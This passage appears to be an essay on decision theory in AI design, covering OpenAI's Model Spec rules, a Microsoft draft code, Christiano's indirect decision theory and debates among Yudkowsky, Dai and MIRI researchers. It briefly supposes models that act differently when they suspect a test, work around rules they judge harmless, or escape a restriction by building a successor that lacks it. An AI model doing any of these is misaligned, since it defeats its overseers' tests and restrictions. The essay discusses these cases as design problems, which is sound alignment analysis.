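OpenAI also separates its own aim from the procedure it wants its models to follow. Before the October revision, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity was its goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should follow the chain of command even if some people dislike the result in a particular case. This resembles the separation between criterion and decision procedure, but OpenAI's argument for it is based on people's autonomy, not on predictors or copies. If models obeyed only those instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everybody.

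Under one of the root-level rules, a model that suspects it is in a test or simulation should still treat the side effects of its actions as real, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. Suppose a shortcut saves 5 units of value and, outside a test, causes 100 units of damage. A model that relied on its own guess would take the shortcut whenever it was more than 95% sure of being in a test. Under the rule, it doesn't take the shortcut however sure it is. This protects against models that overestimate their ability to recognise tests, and against people who disguise real tasks as tests. In Newcomb's problem, an agent might take one box because it could be a simulation. A model that dismissed a test as unreal would draw the opposite lesson from the same possibility. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects should count as well.

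The revised Spec also tells models not to get round a restriction through delegation or indirect action. A model that obeyed this rule couldn't escape a restriction by writing a successor that lacked it, as a CDT agent might if it expected different code to yield more utility.

Under Microsoft's draft code of September 2026, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Suppose a model works around a rule only when it judges this harmless. If it gains 1 each time it is right but loses 100 the 2% of the time it is wrong, it loses 1.02 per attempt on average. Failing the task is then the better policy, even though each attempt looked worthwhile to the model at the time. Here too, a designer can reach this conclusion under any of the main decision theories, because it depends only on how often the model misjudges. The model must still judge what counts as a workaround and how to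 do as much of the task as the rules allow.

How much a specification settles also depends on its examples. Mowshowitz complains that in many of OpenAI's new examples, several considerations favour the same answer, so they don't show a model what to do when those considerations conflict.

None of these rules determines whether a purchasing agent should hold out for half of a $10 surplus. A user could decide this by instructing the agent to refuse any share under $5. The user then becomes the designer of that policy and has to consider whether the other side will learn of the instruction before making its offer.

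### Indirect decision theory

A designer might instead leave the choice of decision theory to the AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues for this in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. He starts from a familiar proposal for values. No one can write down a complete account of what they value, so a designer could define the value of a world by what they would think of it on reflection:

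U(w) = the value the designer would give to world w after ideal reflection

An agent with this goal still needs a decision theory, because someone has to say what it means for a world to depend on an act. In the formulas for CDT, EDT and UDT, that is the part on which the theories differ. Christiano suggests applying the definition to acts directly:

U′(a) = the value the designer would give to doing a after ideal reflection

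The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected U′. It doesn't need to start with a theory of how outcomes depend on acts, or with the designer's probabilities for different worlds. The designer would settle both during the reflection, and the agent only has to estimate the result.

In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent might assign probability k to the designer ending up with EDT's values for the two choices, and 1 − k to the designer ending up with CDT's. Taking one box is better by $979,000 in the first case and worse by $1,000 in the second, so the agent takes one box if k is above 1/980. It acts like someone hedging between the two theories, and faces the same difficulty in justifying a common scale for the theories' values.

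Christiano admits that the proposal feels like a cheat and that it doesn't remove the engineering problem, since a successful AI must still be able to work out what its acts would lead to. He thinks the proposal only spares the designer from committing to one philosophical account of what "lead to" means.

Christiano argues that the imagined reflection only has to be as wise as the AI, so it doesn't have to foresee the consequences of every act. If an act would turn out well for a reason the AI can't anticipate, the AI couldn't have chosen the act for that reason anyway. He also thinks judging today's acts takes much less wisdom than judging entire worlds, whose value someone might understand only after becoming a very different person.

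He is less sure about how a superintelligent system would work inside. Such a system probably won't calculate an expected value for each act and pick the highest, since it will also have to decide what to think about. Its many parts may need a shared purpose to organise them, and "maximise expected U" might serve that function where "maximise expected U′" would not. Christiano regards this as the best reason to study decision theory now. He considers it a weaker reason than people often assume, and he isn't convinced that designers can't delegate the subject. (One supporter of updateless theories reports that Christiano nonetheless thinks them obviously better suited to building AI than CDT or EDT.)

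OpenAI's revised Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, allows a model to consider how a user would respond to better information or more time to think, and to help the user reflect. But the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. The same applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI. An agent that maximises expected U′, by contrast, acts on such a prediction, at least until someone corrects it. Under OpenAI's rule, a model that thought its developers would come to favour UDT should tell them so and let them decide. This is safer if the model is a poor judge of what people would conclude, but it doesn't help in a negotiation that ends before anyone can reply.

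### Whether reflection would lead to one theory

Christiano's proposal relies on the designer's reflection. A more common suggestion is that an AI could correct its own decision theory as it improves itself. If its theory lets others exploit it, a clever enough system should notice the losses and fix the theory as it would any other flawed component.

Yudkowsky objects that such self-correction can lead to different theories depending on which one the agent starts with. An agent that starts with CDT ends with CDT's successor, not FDT, so a system that has stopped revising its theory hasn't necessarily found the one its designer would want. He compares this to goals, which an AI also won't correct simply by becoming more capable.

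One participant in an online discussion thought decision theories were more like values than like beliefs about facts, so there was no reason to expect intelligent agents to converge on one. Another found that extremely unlikely, since greater intelligence should reliably lead agents to cooperate with their copies. The first agreed about copies but replied that CDT and EDT agents would turn into different kinds of agents. A third pointed out that CDT agents would arrange to cooperate with only some copies.

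The second participant accepted this and compared it to probabilities. People with different priors often come to agree as evidence accumulates, but someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of zero will never come to believe it. Decision theories might likewise fall into a few groups, with agreement only within each group. He guessed that all the minds anyone builds will fall into the same group, but said he wasn't confident and that no one had studied the question.

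Yudkowsky's objection is strong against an AI that uses its current decision theory to judge changes to that theory. It is weaker against Christiano's proposal, in which the agent is built to estimate the designer's conclusions and act on them, so it has no separate theory to protect. But designers also start from different intuitions and might reach different conclusions after reflection. A company would then have to decide whose conclusions the agent should follow, much as it has to decide whose prior to use.

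Yudkowsky raised another difficulty in 2012, when he doubted any plan to have an AI compute the answer to a philosophical question that its designers couldn't answer themselves. Such questions are hard because we don't know which procedure would give the right answer. Yudkowsky thought that if we knew the procedure, we could probably find the answer ourselves with little computing power. In Christiano's proposal, the unknown procedure is ideal reflection. "What I would conclude after thinking carefully for a long time" specifies an answer only if we can say what counts as thinking carefully, and we may disagree about that for the same reasons we disagree about Newcomb's problem.

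Dai, who first proposed UDT, would still prefer an AI to work out decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy, because any theory that people write down now may have a flaw that other agents can exploit. He would have a superhuman system spend its computing power on philosophy before acting at scale on any particular theory. His main fear is that it would do the philosophy badly. He expects subtler mistakes than settling on CDT or its successor. For example, the AI might simulate another agent for too long and so give that agent a reason to commit to a one-sided deal. An AI can make that mistake before it settles on a theory, so a designer who leaves the theory open still has to decide how the AI should behave while it thinks.

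### Whether the choice can wait

People who agree that decision theory matters in principle disagree about how soon designers need to solve it. Dai recalls an early worry at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, that an AI with the wrong theory might give in to threats, lose commitment races or fail to cooperate with other AIs. MIRI later gave a different explanation in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems it works on. The worry there is that researchers have the wrong basic concepts of what an agent is, and that developers who build powerful systems with those concepts will not understand what they have built. The survey denies that the concern is about real systems that turn out to be "bad at counterfactuals".

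The survey illustrates the confusion with an agent that may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent knows its own code. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 would bring it more than taking the $10, and if it can't find one, it takes the $10. Now consider this statement:

S: if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing

If the agent proved S, it would take the $5. The first half of S would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not be taking the $10, and logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent can prove this. The logician Martin Löb showed that anyone who can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true can also prove the statement. So if the agent searches for long enough, it proves S and takes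 the $5.

This problem involves no predictor or copy of the agent, and taking the $10 is obviously the right choice. The agent goes wrong because it has no sound way to consider an act that it can prove it won't perform. Making it slightly unsure of its own behaviour doesn't reliably help. A robot that almost always turns left might believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so avoid turning right because it expects the damage to have other bad effects.

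No one expects to build a commercial AI system that searches for proofs in this way, and *Embedded Agency* doesn't predict one. That weakens the example as a warning about any particular product, but the example still shows that the formulas for choosing an act leave out something people do without effort. A defender of MIRI's research made the point more generally in an online discussion, saying that it would be fine for an AI to reason correctly without anyone having designed it to. But CDT and EDT, the defender argued, give such strange advice in some cases that we have probably misunderstood something basic about decisions.

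Yudkowsky's more practical reason is that programmers should understand a theory one step more sophisticated than the program they write, so that they know what they are giving up. For example, quicksort is a fast but intricate way of sorting a list, and a programmer might choose the simpler mergesort because it is easier to debug. Yudkowsky would trust that choice more from someone who understood quicksort. Similarly, a developer who builds a limited CDT agent should know enough about the alternatives to see which limits keep it safe.

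Cohen accepts much of MIRI's general outlook but doesn't consider decision theory a priority, because he expects a CDT agent to replace itself with something better. He would move the effort to problems that he thinks designers must solve to align an AI at all, such as getting it to recognise the things we care about in its own model of the world, and giving it goals that concern the world itself and still apply in new situations. He adds that no one has fully defined FDT, which is a reason to build the agent that people know how to specify. This argument is weaker against Yudkowsky's advice than against a demand for a finished theory, because a team can learn where CDT goes wrong without having worked out what should replace it.

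A similar disagreement arose over relying on what one researcher called "Son of X", meaning whatever an agent with decision theory X would turn itself into. The researcher objected that this is opaque, since we would have to work out what X will build and then what that new agent will do. They also found it unmotivated, because anyone with a good reason to like the new agent would describe it directly instead of calling it Son of X.

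Another researcher replied that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. He granted that a poor decision theory would do some harm in the short term, but he thought other problems were far more pressing, such as making a powerful search or learning process serve its designer's aims when people can check only a few of its results. He expected these problems to be fatal by default. Every research agenda he knew of needed solutions to them, and he didn't expect progress on decision theory to make them easier to solve. He also saw a reasonable chance that the subject would become obsolete if people found better ways to build AI around limited tasks or around human approval of individual actions.

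In his reply, he treats trust as all or nothing. But a designer can trust an agent's goals and its beliefs about the world and still object to its view of what it can influence, as in Retro Blackmail. The complaint about opacity is also more serious for a trained system than for a short program. Training can shift how a model treats its copies, so a developer has to test the model that will make the decisions, and tests of X reveal little about a successor that doesn't exist yet.

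Others in these discussions took positions in between. One said that decision theory came up in almost every conversation he had about AI safety or strategy, but that he wouldn't work on it now because he doubted that more thought would bring quick results. Another answered that people who understand the basic points can predict how AI systems will behave without a new theory. The first replied that even very able people still disagree about the supposedly basic points.

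A company that runs a model on its own computers can retrain or replace it, so the choice is less final than these arguments suggest. If the model handles threats badly, the company loses whatever people extract before the next version. But the company can't recall published or stolen weights, and it may not be able to undo an agreement the model has already made for a customer. A developer who wants to leave the theory open therefore has most reason to settle those cases in advance, for instance by limiting which agreements the model may make without a person's approval.
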